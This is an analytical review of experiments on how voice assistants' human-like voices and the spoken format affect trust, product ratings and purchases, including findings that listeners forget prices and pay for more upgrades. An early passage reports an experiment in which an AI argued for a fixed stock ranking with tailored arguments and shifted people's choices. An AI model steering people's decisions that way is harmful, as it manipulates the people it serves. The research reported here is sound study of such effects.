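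In *Talking body*, people liked the more human-sounding voices better but did not trust them significantly more. Stated trust can also rise without any change in behaviour. Alipour and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Kulms and Kopp in which people said they trusted an agent more when it looked more human. When they had to use its advice, they went by how good the advice was, and the agent's appearance made no difference. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites a charity experiment in which an AI's personality changed how trustworthy and competent it seemed but not how much people donated.

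Rahman and colleagues found the reverse in their own experiment. They had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and then rank them again. The AI matched its conversational style to some participants' personalities, fitted its arguments to others' circumstances and values, and did both or neither for the rest. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same throughout.

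Matching the style, which is the closer of the two to giving an assistant a congenial voice, had no reliable effect on the rankings or on trust. Tailoring the arguments to each person did change the rankings. The share of people who reconsidered rose from 35% to 59%, and they moved towards the AI's choice. People who received tailored arguments noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced, but they rated the AI as no more trustworthy, likeable or correct than the others did.

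The experiment involved stocks rather than consumer products, and it didn't vary the voice. But it shows that a trust questionnaire can badly miss what an assistant is doing, and most of the available evidence comes from questionnaires. Of the 33 studies that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, 24 measured trust only by asking people about it, and only seven looked at behaviour.

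## How social cues affect opinions of the recommended product

A shopper can like Alexa's voice, and even trust Alexa, without thinking any better of the headphones it recommends. A human-like voice can sell products by winning trust only if the good impression of the assistant carries over to the product. Few experiments test this directly, and one that did produced the opposite of the expected result.

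Researchers look for this carry-over in several measures. *Credibility* is how far people find the information in a recommendation believable, true or factual. *Product attitude*, which many studies call product evaluation, is how favourably people judge the product itself. *Decision satisfaction* is how content people are, before using the product, with what they chose, what they turned down and how they decided. These measures don't always go together, since someone may believe what a recommendation says about a pair of headphones and still find them ugly.

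The influence of social cues should also depend on the kind of product. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search products, which people can judge from facts before they buy, from experience products, which they can judge only by using them. A calculator is mostly a search product, while wine is mostly an experience product. Headphones are a bit of both, since shoppers can read the battery life on the box but can't tell how the headphones will feel after two hours. Shoppers have more reason to rely on someone else's opinion when they can't judge a product from facts, so a likeable assistant should have the most influence on opinions of experience products.

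### Why liking the assistant might help the product

Whang (2018), in *Voice Shopping*, draws on research about friendship and television to argue that people's feelings about a voice assistant could carry over to the products it recommends. People can't examine every product themselves, so they adopt other people's opinions, especially those of people they feel close to. Viewers of home-shopping programmes can even feel close to a host who doesn't know them, and Park and Lennon linked these parasocial relationships to impulse buying. Colliander and Dahlén found that readers thought better of a brand when a blogger published a message about it than when an online magazine published the same message. If people can form a similar relationship with an assistant, they should also respond more favourably to its recommendations.

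A host or blogger can claim to have tried the product, but listeners know that Alexa has never worn the headphones it recommends. A listener who feels close to Alexa therefore still learns nothing about how they fit. A listener who thinks of the assistant as a person may also start to wonder what it gains from the sale.

Older work on human-like recommendation agents doesn't settle the question. *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behavior* (Flavián, Akdim and Casaló, 2023) cites a 2009 study of such agents by Qiu and Benbasat for the idea that human-like technology makes an interaction more intimate and increases trust. Whang objects that this line of research, which put avatars (on-screen characters) on shopping websites, examined how sociable the website felt, not whether people formed a relationship with the recommender.

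### A voice assistant against a website

*I Like Your Suggestion!* (Whang and Im, 2020) reports two experiments that Whang had run earlier. Whang and Im expected people to find a voice assistant more human than a website, to feel closer to it for that reason, and to think better of whatever it recommended.

In the first experiment, 85 people aged 18 to 36 spent ten minutes alone with either an Amazon Echo or the Amazon website. Some made practical requests, such as a multiplication, and others made sociable ones, such as "Alexa, do you love me?" The nearest equivalents on the website included browsing the Amazon blog. Everyone then imagined buying herbal tea for a neighbour who had taken in a parcel, and watched a video of the purchase. During the order, the assistant or the website recommended an extra product that shoppers often buy with the tea. This product was the same in both versions.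 Participants rated it, then rated Alexa or the website.

The second experiment, run online with 418 people, replaced Amazon with an invented retailer called AROA. Its "assistant" was an unbranded Bluetooth speaker to which Whang had added recordings of Alexa's replies. Participants imagined buying a beach mat, and the recommended extra was either a beach towel or sunscreen.

The website did better on every measure in both experiments. These are the average ratings on seven-point scales:

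| | Voice assistant | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: human-likeness | 3.51 | 4.14 |
| Experiment 1: parasocial relationship | 4.26 | 4.97 |
| Experiment 1: recommended product | 4.56 | 5.32 |
| Experiment 2: human-likeness | 3.71 | 4.36 |
| Experiment 2: parasocial relationship | 4.19 | 4.73 |
| Experiment 2: recommended product | 4.78 | 5.01 |

It's odd that people found a website more human than a voice assistant. Between the two experiments, Whang asked 40 other people to rate how human a voice assistant, a website and a computer seemed in general, without naming a company. They rated the assistant highest at 3.45, followed by the computer at 2.66 and the website at 2.49, as most people would expect.

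Whang and Im propose that people using a retailer's website think of the company and the staff behind it, but treat an assistant as a separate character that is plainly a machine. After the first experiment, participants who had used the website often told Whang how much they trusted Amazon, while those who had used the Echo talked about Alexa. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the second experiment doesn't fit it very well, because AROA had no staff or history for participants to remember. Both groups knew it only from a short description of a 40-year-old company with 11,718 stores.

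A simpler explanation for the product ratings is that only the website showed pictures, which reveal much more about a towel than about sunscreen. The towel scored 5.14 on the website and 4.69 with the assistant, whereas the sunscreen scored 4.89 with both. Whang acknowledges that the pictures could have caused this difference. But they don't obviously explain why the website also seemed more human, since it did so even among people who were offered sunscreen.

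Participants in the sunscreen group felt about half a point closer to the website than to the assistant, yet they rated the sunscreen no higher. This counts somewhat against the idea that closeness carries over to the product, but doesn't refute it. In Whang's analysis, each extra point of closeness goes with a product rating 0.34 points higher, so half a point should add only about 0.17. An experiment with roughly a hundred people in each group could easily miss a difference that small.

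Whang and Im still see support for their theory because people rated the product higher when they felt closer to the recommender, regardless of which one they had used. In the second experiment, the website scored 0.65 points higher on human-likeness. Each additional point of human-likeness was associated with 0.56 more points of closeness, and each additional point of closeness with a product rating 0.34 points higher. Multiplying these figures gives an effect through human-likeness and closeness of about 0.12 points, roughly half of the website's total advantage.

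Only the first of those three numbers comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations, and participants rated the product before they rated the website or the assistant, so liking a towel may have made them feel more warmly towards the shop that offered it. The experiments therefore show that the website's recommendations did better than the assistant's, but not that human-likeness was the reason.

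Sociable requests did not reliably change people's opinions of the recommended product. People liked it slightly less after asking Alexa for compliments (4.41) than after giving it practical tasks (4.76), and the gap was similar for the website, but chance could explain both differences. Participants hardly noticed that they were being sociable. Even those who asked Alexa whether it loved them rated the conversation near the middle of a scale from social to task-oriented.

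### How two effects can cancel out

Websites and speakers differ in many ways, so it makes sense to compare assistants with each other instead. Reinkemeier, Gnewuch and Toporowski (2022) did so in *Can Humanizing Voice Assistants Unleash the Potential of Voice Commerce?*, a laboratory experiment with 323 people. The humanized assistant gave people a stronger sense of social presence and of parasocial interaction, the impression during a conversation that the exchange goes both ways. People who felt more parasocial interaction thought better of their relationship with the assistant and were more willing to shop with it.

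But humanizing the assistant also had a negative direct effect on parasocial interaction. The positive effect through social presence was larger, so the overall effect was still positive. Reinkemeier and colleagues suggest that such opposing effects may explain why the results of earlier studies of human-like assistants conflict.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that a human-like voice raises social presence by 0.8 points, and that each point of social presence adds 0.5 points of parasocial interaction. Suppose also that the voice puts people off in some other way, perhaps because it leads them to expect more understanding than the software has, and that this costs 0.35 points. The total effect is then

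0.8 × 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.40 − 0.35 = +0.05

Both effects are sizable, but their sum is close to zero. If ratings typically vary by about a point and each version of the assistant has 100 listeners, chance alone will often move the difference between the groups by 0.14 points. Researchers who looked only at the total effect would conclude that the voice doesn't matter.

The net effect can also be positive or negative. If listeners mind the imitation less, so that it subtracts only 0.15 points, the same voice raises ratings by 0.25 points overall. If they mind it more, so that it subtracts 0.60, the voice lowers ratings by 0.20. So three teams could run the same experiment with different products or participants and report a benefit, no effect and a harm.

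Statistical analysis can show a negative direct effect when there isn't one, so a negative estimate isn't enough to explain a disappointing result. The direct effect compares people who felt the same amount of social presence but heard different assistants. Someone who feels a strong presence from a plain, mechanical assistant probably bonds easily with devices and would report a lot of parasocial interaction with almost any of them, while someone who feels the same presence from a very human-like assistant may be quite ordinary. Comparing these two groups makes the human-like assistant look worse than it is. This bias is hard to rule out because researchers can't assign social presence at random, just as they can't assign trust.

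The outcome in this experiment was also willingness to shop with the assistant. That is a judgement of the assistant as a way to shop, and someone could be happy to order by voice without thinking any better of a particular pair of headphones.

### Assistants against online reviews

Flavián and colleagues compared a voice assistant with a written customer review. In their first experiment, 130 people imagined buying a suitcase (the search product) to impress a partner's parents or booking a restaurant (the experience product) for an anniversary. They received the same short recommendation either as text or in a synthetic female voice.

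Listeners found the recommendation somewhat more credible than readers did. People who found it credible also found it more useful and were more inclined to buy the product. The analysis therefore estimated that voice indirectly increased purchase intention through credibility and usefulness. Flavián and colleagues conclude that recommendations from voice assistants are more effective than online reviews.

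The paper's own correlation table makes the first experiment look much less favourable to voice. People who heard the recommendation were practically no keener to buy than people who read it. The plain correlation between voice and purchase intention was 0.02, which measures the total effect because the researchers assigned voice or text at random. The correlation between voice and intention to recommend the product to others was slightly negative.

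Both findings can be true if something else about the voice put people off. The published correlations imply that the voice raised intention by about 0.15 standardised units through credibility and usefulness, and lowered it by about 0.13 through everything else. The model could not capture the negative effect because it allowed voice to affect intention only through credibility and usefulness. The cause of the negative effect is unknown. One possible cause is the script, since the assistant said things like "Last week, I bought a C. K. L suitcase", which is normal in a customer's review but strange coming from a voice assistant.

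In a second experiment, 401 people made a yes-or-no decision instead of giving a rating, and this time the voice did better than text. Neither experiment varied how human the voice sounded, so both only compare hearing with reading.

The expected difference between search and experience products didn't appear. People found recommendations for the suitcase more credible than those for the restaurant, but the voice didn't help one significantly more than the other. In Whang's second experiment, however, the website improved opinions of the towel but not the sunscreen. Pictures would explain the disagreement, since neither version of the suitcase or restaurant recommendation relied on them.

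### Assistants against salespeople

If sounding human helps to sell a product, an actual person should sell it even better. Rohden, Espartel and Lopes (2025) tested this in *From Voice to Choice*, using two experiments with a total of 614 people. Participants imagined getting a recommendation from either a salesperson or a voice assistant. They were more inclined to follow the salesperson's advice and buy the product. They also rated the salesperson as warmer and more credible, and the researchers found that these two judgements helped to explain the difference.

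A more human-like assistant might close part of this gap, but the result doesn't show that assistant makers would achieve this by making the voice warmer. The participants knew which adviser was human, and some of a salesperson's credibility presumably comes from having handled the goods and having to face customers who return them, neither of which an assistant gains from better speech synthesis.

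Rohden and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking things through, were more critical of the assistant's recommendations than people with a low need for cognition. One possible explanation is that a pleasant manner works mainly on people who don't examine the advice closely. Although the salesperson had persuaded them more, participants in general said they would be more willing to use voice assistants in future, probably because they are convenient.

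### Tone, age and gender

Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, tested only voice assistants and varied how they sounded. Their 335 participants heard synthetic voices read Amazon reviews of six household products, such as hand soap, and said how likely they were to buy each product. They then rated how "compelling" and "convincing" the voice was. The scenario, voices and number of participants match those in *Building Trust Through Voice*, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

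Positive and neutral voices seemed more persuasive than negative ones, and people who found the voice more persuasive were more likely to follow the review's advice, whether it was for or against the product. The paper presents this as tone influencing purchase decisions, but in its statistical model, tone had an effect of +0.115 through persuasiveness and a direct effect of −0.26, for a total of about −0.15. On these figures, a more positive tone made the voice seem more persuasive but, overall, made people slightly less likely to follow the review's advice.

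That negative total is also uncertain, because it relies on the model's estimate of how people would respond to a cheerful voice paired with a bad review, a combination nobody heard.

Participants' comments suggest that an enthusiastic tone can increase or reduce trust. Some took enthusiasm as a sign of sincerity and found flat voices boring, while one said an enthusiastic voice made them "suspicious that it's selling something".

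The voice's age and gender mattered only in combination. A middle-aged woman's voice was about 0.4 standard deviations less persuasive than either a middle-aged man's or a younger woman's. Listeners said the middle-aged man sounded knowledgeable and the younger woman soothing, which are familiar stereotypes. Neither age nor gender had a detectable direct effect on the likelihood of buying. In *Building Trust Through Voice*, neither had a detectable effect on trust, so a voice can apparently be more convincing without seeming more trustworthy.

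The results of Flavián and colleagues' second experiment also favoured men, but only weakly. The difference in purchase decisions could well be due to chance, and the "male" group combined people who heard a man's voice with people who read a review under a man's name.

### When the purpose of the product changes the result

*Online recommenders' anthropomorphism improves user response to hedonic and benefit-based product appeals* (Trzebiński, Marciniak and Kulczycka, 2023) describes earlier experiments by Kim and Duhachek in which machines persuaded people better with a product's attributes than with its benefits. An attribute is a fact about the product, such as a 30-hour battery, and a benefit is what that fact does for the owner, such as letting them get through a long flight without a charger. The proposed reason is that people don't think of machines as having goals of their own, so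 it seems out of place for one to talk about what matters in a person's life.

Making a service robot seem more human reversed which type of recommendation was more persuasive. Its attribute-based recommendation was more persuasive than its benefit-based one when the robot had no human name, but less persuasive when the robot had a name and a description that called it "conscious". In the same researchers' test of a gym advertisement with a voice assistant, "How to exercise?" worked better than "Why to exercise?" only when nothing suggested that the assistant could learn.

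Whether people are buying for pleasure makes a similar difference. Longoni and Cian found that people were more interested in an algorithm's recommendation than a human's when they wanted something useful, but not when they wanted something enjoyable. Wien and Peluso found that people buying for pleasure took more notice of a human than of an AI pictured as a robot, and that giving the recommender a human name and appearance made its advice about pleasure more persuasive. For headphones, this would mean that a plain assistant works just as well for finding a pair that blocks out office noise, and that a human-like one has an advantage only when it describes how good the music will sound. However, most of this evidence comes from robots, pictures and text, so applying it to voices is still a prediction.

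Trzebiński and colleagues tried a much smaller social cue. They asked 250 young adults in Poland to test a fictitious website that recommended smartphones. One version used the first person ("I have prepared a recommendation") and showed the outline of a head. The other used impersonal wording ("A recommendation has been prepared") and showed no outline. Participants thought the human-like version was better able to learn about its users, and those who thought the website could learn found it more appropriate for the site to talk about benefits.

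This doesn't show that people thought better of the phone, because they can find a remark appropriate without being persuaded by it. The wording and the outline also changed together, so the experiment can't show that "I" made the difference. But it suggests a different reason that human-likeness might help. People may infer that a recommender that talks like a person understands what people want, even if they feel no friendship towards it. That inference is wrong if the software doesn't learn anything about them.

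### Trust and the number of options people hear

The clearest evidence that people's impression of an assistant can change how they feel about a purchase comes from an experiment that did not vary the assistant's voice. Mari and Algesheimer (2021), in *The Role of Trusting Beliefs in Voice Assistants during Voice Shopping*, had 180 students in Zurich order a pack of batteries from Alexa over a video call. Beforehand, a third of the students read a made-up consumer report praising voice assistants' competence, goodwill and honesty in shopping, a third read one criticising them, and a third read nothing.

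Alexa then offered one brand at a time until the student accepted one. It described every brand the same way, and the brands' order and prices were random. The batteries on offer were therefore equally good, on average, in all three groups, but students who had read the favourable report were more satisfied with their decision (4.66 out of 7) than those who had read no report (4.17) or the critical report (3.83).

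So trust in the assistant can carry over, at least to satisfaction with the decision. But the report explicitly described the assistant to students as good or bad at the exact task they were about to give it. A warm voice doesn't convey anything that specific, so it might affect satisfaction much less.

Trust was also associated with hearing fewer options. Students who read the critical report listened to 2.5 brands on average, compared with 1.9 for those who read the favourable one and 1.7 for those who read nothing. Across the groups, 60% bought the first brand Alexa offered, and 83% stopped within the first three. These students had little reason to be choosy about batteries, and people would probably listen to more options when buying headphones.

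Mari and Algesheimer argue that distrust lowers satisfaction partly by making people listen to more options. Students who had read the critical report heard 0.86 more brands than those who had read nothing, and each extra brand was associated with 0.19 points less satisfaction, which implies a loss of about 0.17 points. But dissatisfaction could instead be the cause of the longer search, since someone who rejects three packs of batteries in a row probably hasn't heard one they like.

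The results for the students who had read no report don't fit well with the idea that trust makes people accept the first suggestion. These students trusted Alexa less than those who had read the favourable report, yet 73% of them took the first brand, compared with 60% of the favourable-report group and 47% of those who had read the critical report. Mari and Algesheimer suspect that the students who had read nothing weren't paying much attention. A company that measures trust by sales of the first brand suggested could easily mistake indifference for trust.

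### Imagined purchases, students and stated intentions

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine shopping. Whang's script even told participants that they had done some more research and settled on a product, so they made no choice of their own before hearing the recommendation. Participants were probably more generous in their opinions than they would have been if they were spending their own money. But the experiments could also understate the assistant's influence. Whang points out that real voice shopping leaves little time to think, and a hurried shopper may rely on the assistant more than someone calmly filling in a questionnaire.

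Young people are heavily overrepresented in these studies. Whang limited both experiments to people aged 36 or under, and suggests that older people, who are less used to websites, might find a voice assistant more human and feel closer to it. Two thirds of the students in Zurich had never used a voice assistant at home, so their trust was based mostly on the report they had just read. Someone who has used Alexa for five years can also draw on their own experience, including the times it misheard them.

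Nearly all the outcomes are ratings or stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than observed choices, and they were collected within minutes of the recommendation. That timing is reasonable for a search product, because the facts about it won't change. It is too early for an experience product, because participants haven't yet used the beach towel or eaten at the restaurant. If a charming assistant oversells a pair of headphones, the buyer may only find out a week later, after data collection has ended.

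## Hearing a recommendation compared with reading it

Hearing a recommendation may make people more likely to accept it, regardless of how human the voice sounds, because they have to compare products from memory. Several teams have tested this explanation, mostly by recording what people chose rather than how they felt about the assistant.

### What listening demands

Psychologists describe speech as ephemeral, meaning that it is gone once heard. A reader can glance back at a price, but a listener has to hold it in working memory, the limited mental store that keeps a phone number available between hearing it and dialling it. The demand a task makes on this store is called cognitive load. If the assistant moves on from the price to the battery life, the listener has to hold both in working memory at once.

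Because spoken information is gone once it is heard, it may also make listeners hurry by strengthening their need for closure, the wish to settle a question and stop thinking about it. A listener under heavy cognitive load compares products badly even with plenty of time, whereas one who wants closure might be able to compare them well but decides too soon to do so.

Alexa gives shoppers about eight seconds to answer, according to *AI-Assisted Shopping on Voice Assistants* (Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer, 2025). In that paper's experiment with 484 Alexa shoppers, people who considered fewer products were more satisfied with their decision, as in an earlier experiment by Mari and Algesheimer. Shoppers may therefore not feel that they are missing anything.

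Listening is less demanding when people can replay what they heard. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people compared AI answers as text or as audio clips with playback controls. Listeners took 136 seconds per comparison and readers took 79, but both groups rated the task about equally difficult. With replay, the added demand of listening seems to be mostly time. Someone shopping by voice in a busy kitchen is less likely to take that extra time.

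### Whether people follow advice they hear

*The Effect of Auditory and Visual Recommendations on Choice* (Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav, 2023) reports five online experiments with 6,103 adults. Participants were more likely to follow a recommendation when they heard it than when they read it. This was true for both human and automated voices, and for both imagined choices and choices with real consequences.

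In *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen*, Reese (2023) describes the advantage of spoken over written recommendations as small but consistent. The products included brownies, blenders and beer. *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, a poster about the team's early studies, reports a study in which 778 people chose between two word games, only one of them recommended, and then had to play the game they chose. The difference between listeners and readers was 0.382 on the log-odds scale of a logistic model. If that figure is the full gap between the groups, the odds of taking the recommended game were e^0.382, or about 1.47, times as high for listeners. If half of the readers had taken it, about 59% of the listeners would have.

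Two of the team's tests suggest that human-likeness doesn't explain this effect. In the first, 724 people heard a recommendation, read it in handwriting or read it in type. Listeners followed the advice more often than people who read the handwriting, even though the source seemed less human to the listeners. In the second, the researchers showed a written recommendation one word at a time and made each word disappear soon after. People followed this text as often as they followed speech, so the disappearance of the words can apparently produce the whole effect without sound.

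An early study with 396 people can't show on its own that human and automated voices are equally effective. It presented only the automated voice as Google's, and Google's reputation could have made up for a less persuasive voice. The study does show that an automated voice can be more effective than text.

The researchers explain the effect partly by need for closure, which their participants experienced as a sense of urgency. This explanation fits the vanishing text well. It may not extend to complicated purchases, though, because the recommendations were short and simple and participants chose almost immediately. Levav told Reese that information has less influence later, when it is less prominent in people's minds. Someone who hears about headphones on Monday may no longer feel any urgency when buying on Friday.

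Speech may also influence people by strengthening their feelings about what they hear. In another of the team's early studies, 592 people either heard or read headlines about bad events in various places. Listeners found the places less appealing as travel destinations than readers did, but they didn't believe the headlines any more. This result fits poorly with Flavián and colleagues' explanation that spoken recommendations are more influential because they seem more credible and useful.

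Feelings can make a product more or less appealing. The University of Chicago's *All research* describes three experiments in which 984 people judged new technologies more favourably after hearing about their advantages and disadvantages than after reading about them, partly because speech produced more positive feelings. The American Marketing Association describes research in which people who heard about a health product were more likely to remember its risks, while readers remembered its risks and benefits more evenly. Distraction made listeners' memories even more one-sided. If speech makes vivid information more influential, it helps a seller only when the product's benefits are more vivid than its drawbacks.

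### Choosing the recommended product, or nothing

*Not-so Easy Listening* (Munz and Morwitz, 2020), a working paper with fifteen experiments, traces the difficulty of choosing among products described aloud to the difficulty of comparing them. Listeners had more trouble telling the products apart than readers did. They chose the recommended product more often than readers did, but also put off choosing more often.

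Recommended products could therefore make up a larger share of a shop's voice sales without the shop selling more of them. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 out of 100 people on a website buy something, and 40% of those buyers choose the recommended headphones. The shop sells 32 pairs. By voice, only 64 out of 100 people buy something, but half of them choose the recommended headphones, so the shop again sells 32 pairs. The recommendation looks more persuasive by voice, but the shop has lost 16 sales of other products. An experiment should let people leave without buying so that it can detect such losses.

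The postponed decisions don't fit well with need for closure, which ought to make people decide sooner. The difference may come from the answers people could give. In the early studies by Mariadassou and colleagues, people picked one of two or three options, so accepting the recommendation was the quickest way to finish. When people can also say "not now", that is just as quick and costs nothing.

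In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz describes newer experiments from the same project, with more than 4,000 participants. Munz distinguishes information that people can judge on its own, such as "brand new" or "recommended", from information that means little without a comparison. Most people can't say whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary until they learn that another dictionary has 10,000. Listeners have particular trouble with information that needs a comparison. When people rated a multivitamin against recommended amounts of its ingredients, listeners were less enthusiastic than readers about a good one and less critical of a bad one.

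In one experiment, people wanted to reorder snack bars that were no longer available. The seller offered a substitute with larger bars, better nutrition and higher customer ratings. Most people who read the offer accepted it, but those who heard it were significantly less likely to. This is compatible with the finding that listeners follow recommendations more, because the word "recommended" needs no comparison, whereas the advantages of the new bars were only clear to someone who remembered the old ones. Speech therefore seems to help products with an attractive label but hurt those whose advantages depend on comparing numbers. Listeners did better when the seller stated the comparison, for example by giving the extra grams of protein.

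### Paying more by voice

Shoppers may give a number such as a price less weight when they hear it than when they read it, which would weaken the case for headphones whose only advantage is that they cost less. *Splurging with Alexa* (Park, Han and Sela, 2026) tested whether people who shop by voice buy more upgrades, meaning more expensive options with some extra benefit.

Park and colleagues first analysed records from a company that rents films and programmes to people at home. In 2018, its customers could order with a remote control or, if they adopted one, a voice assistant connected to the television. The researchers compared the six months before and after adoption in 15,585 households. The average cost of a rental rose by 21.81%, the number of rentals fell by 3.24%, and total spending rose by 10.25%. The increases remained after adjusting for how much people had browsed, which makes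 impatience alone a less likely explanation.

These data are correlational. Park and colleagues argue that the increase can't reflect the season or the economy because households adopted the assistant on different dates. But each household is still compared with itself at an earlier date, so a steady rise in rental prices would appear in the results whatever the adoption date. A household might also buy voice equipment when it becomes keener on new films, which tend to cost more. A comparison with similar households that never adopted the assistant would have helped.

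Other companies' sales can rise for different reasons after people adopt a voice assistant. *The Effect of Voice AI on Digital Commerce* analyses purchase records from Alibaba, where weekly spending rose by 16.6% in the first four months after customers adopted the Tmall Genie assistant. The proposed reason is that the assistant made product information easier to get, which is nearly the opposite of cognitive load. Convenience is a less likely explanation for the film rentals, because people rented slightly fewer films and paid more for each.

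Park and colleagues also ran experiments that compared an offer made by a voice assistant with the same offer on a screen. The table shows how many people chose the more expensive option.

| Upgrade | Participants | Voice assistant | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a snack to a coffee | 171 | 74.1% | 60.0% |
| Faster shipping | 191 | 44.4% | 30.0% |
| A stadium seat with a better view | 175 | 74.0% | 20.4% |
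| Faster shipping for an iPad | 218, including a chatbot group | 51.9% | 23.2% |
| A luxury box of chocolates | 234 | 51.5% | 35.0% |
| Faster shipping for Bose headphones | 216 | 34.3% | 22.2% |

For the coffee purchase, students received $3 (25 Hong Kong dollars) in real money and could keep whatever they didn't spend. Most of the other purchases were imaginary. The coffee result was the least certain, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the voice had no effect.

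The iPad experiment best separates the effect of speech from that of conversation. Some students ordered from a voice assistant, some from a text chatbot with the same script, and the rest from an ordinary webpage. They could have the iPad in 14 days for $2.75 or in two days for $11.75. By voice, 51.9% paid for the faster delivery, compared with 23.8% using the chatbot and 23.2% using the webpage. A back-and-forth conversation therefore made a difference only when people heard it.

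A supplementary experiment tested the effects of hearing and speaking separately. People who heard the offer and answered with a keyboard or mouse still bought more upgrades, but people who read the offer and answered aloud did not. This rules out the idea that people agree because they say "yes" to an assistant.

Confusion alone could explain several rows of the table. People who lose track of both prices and pick at random will take the upgrade half the time, so if most people would normally decline it, confusion raises the figure towards 50%. But it can't raise the figure past 50%, and 74% of voice users chose the better stadium seat. In that experiment at least, listeners must have lost track of more of the reasons against the upgrade than of the reasons for it.

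The chocolate experiment tested for such a loss directly. Alexa offered a standard box for $20.99 and a luxury box reduced from $36.99 to $34.99, and described the luxury flavours in some detail. After choosing, the students answered six multiple-choice questions about the prices and flavours. Voice users got an average of 1.35 price questions right, compared with 2.47 for people who had read the offer. Both groups averaged 1.51 on the flavour questions.

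Park and colleagues conclude that people need analytical effort to weigh a price but can appreciate a benefit, such as "hazelnut with gold flakes", almost at once. The result fits that theory well, but readers remembered far fewer flavours than prices, so memory for flavours had less room to fall among listeners. The students also took the memory test after they had chosen. Someone who has already decided to buy the luxury box may stop caring what the other one cost, so the choice could have affected what they remembered.

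In another experiment, the difference between the webpage and the voice assistant disappeared when the researchers limited people's ability to think analytically. One would expect this if listening already uses up the capacity people need to weigh prices.

### How a listener can miss a price difference

Suppose a shopper asks for headphones under $100. The assistant offers a $79 pair, describes its colour and battery life, and then offers a $97 pair that blocks out noise. A quieter commute is worth $15 to this shopper, but the second pair costs $18 more, so the cheaper pair is the better buy.

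A shopper reading the recommendation can see both prices and quickly subtract one from the other, but a shopper listening to it has to remember $79 while hearing everything that follows. Grenfell-Essam, Ward and Tan (2017), in *Common Modality Effects in Immediate Free Recall and Immediate Serial Recall*, found that people remember the end of a list better when they hear it and the beginning better when they read it. Their lists were single words, but if the same pattern held here, the shopper would remember $97 clearly and forget the $79 needed to judge it.

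If the shopper now thinks that the first pair cost about $85, the difference seems to be only $12. More generally, let b be the value of the extra benefit, d the true price difference, and s the share of that difference the shopper notices. The shopper buys the upgrade when

b > s × d

A careful reader notices the full $18 price difference (s = 1) and buys the cheaper pair, because the upgrade is worth only $15 to them. The listener notices only $12 of the difference (s = 2/3), so the upgrade seems worth buying. The listener ends up $3 worse off, while the shop takes $18 more, an increase of about 23%.

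Forgetting alone doesn't guarantee this outcome, because the shopper could also have remembered the first pair as costing $70, which would make the upgrade look worse than it is. But Park and colleagues found that the errors tend to favour the seller. In their Bose experiment, voice users rated the difference between two shipping prices at 47 on a scale from "very small" (0) to "very big" (100), while people who read the same prices rated it at 59. Participants gave these ratings after choosing, so some may have called the difference small to justify paying it.

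### Burgers and fries

If mental effort makes people favour what is immediately attractive, it should affect more than prices. *From human to AI* (2026), by Lavi Peng, Chandler Yu and Anna Mattila, reports five online and laboratory experiments on ordering food. People were more likely to choose indulgent food when they ordered from a voice AI than from a human employee.

Penn State's *Fries with that?* describes three of the experiments. In one, 117 people watched a one-minute video from the point of view of a customer ordering at a drive-through, with either a voice AI or a human. They then chose between a cheeseburger with fries and a steak salad with a fruit cup. A second experiment repeated this with 123 people and also measured mental tiredness, which the researchers found helped explain the effect. Yu says customers have to concentrate more with an AI and make sure it understands them,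 without the usual social cues.

It's a little surprising that watching somebody else's order for one minute could tire anyone. Another possibility is that people order more freely when no employee is there to judge them. The experiments also compared a machine with a human, not speech with text, so the voice may not have been responsible. *Digital food ordering drives increased indulgence and spending, study reveals* (Delamarter, 2024) reports that people made more indulgent choices on silent digital screens than with printed menus.

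In the third experiment, 164 people watched the voice AI with or without a human-like avatar. The avatar made indulgent choices less common, apparently by reducing mental tiredness. This suggests that human-likeness can weaken the effects of listening instead of adding to them.

### A recorded human and a live one

Park and colleagues also found that the effect of speech can disappear when the speaker is human. They recruited 115 people to order AirPods Pro, with a choice between ten-day shipping for $3.50 and two-day shipping for $9.50. Some spoke to a voice assistant, and others made an audio-only call to a research assistant who followed the same script. Among those who used the voice assistant, 62.9% chose the faster shipping, compared with 39.5% of those who spoke to a human.

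These percentages are 22 of 35 people and 15 of 38. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 46 percentage points. A similar experiment with 191 people makes the finding more believable. In it, 45.3% upgraded with Alexa, 19.6% with a human and 26.3% on a webpage, so listening to a live person did not increase upgrades over the webpage.

A human voice did not weaken the effect of speech in the experiments by Mariadassou and colleagues, probably because the voice was recorded. A recorded sentence is over just as quickly whether a person or a computer speaks it, and neither recording can slow down for a listener who sounds confused. People on a call can repeat themselves, simplify and check that the other person has understood. The 100 consumers questioned by Park and colleagues tended to agree that talking to voice assistants took more effort than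 everyday conversation, with an average of 4.96 on a seven-point scale.

That answer is plausible, but the research assistants had instructions to stick to the script, so they could offer little of the flexibility that is supposed to make human conversation easier. Park and colleagues also told a third group that the human agent was a trainee who might be rigid or hard to understand. Only 35.7% of that group upgraded. If expecting a rigid conversation adds to the load, this warning should have increased upgrades, but there was no sign that it did.

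Shoppers may instead be more careful with their money when they think a person is trying to sell them something. They may also feel more comfortable turning down a person who sounds relaxed about it than a machine that keeps waiting for an answer. The AirPods results cover only the shipping choice, so they can't show whether people who spoke to a human remembered the prices better.

The two teams also measured different things. Mariadassou and colleagues counted how often people followed a recommendation, while Park and colleagues counted how often they paid for something extra. A live person could be good at getting people to follow a recommendation but bad at getting them to pay for extras. In the experiments by Rohden and colleagues, people were more inclined to follow a salesperson's advice than a voice assistant's, but that result doesn't suggest they would forget the price.

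### What smoother assistants might change

Park and colleagues submitted their paper in April 2025, before Amazon made the more conversational Alexa+ widely available in the United States in early February 2026 (Modern Retail, 2026). Their experiments therefore almost certainly tested older, more rigid assistants.

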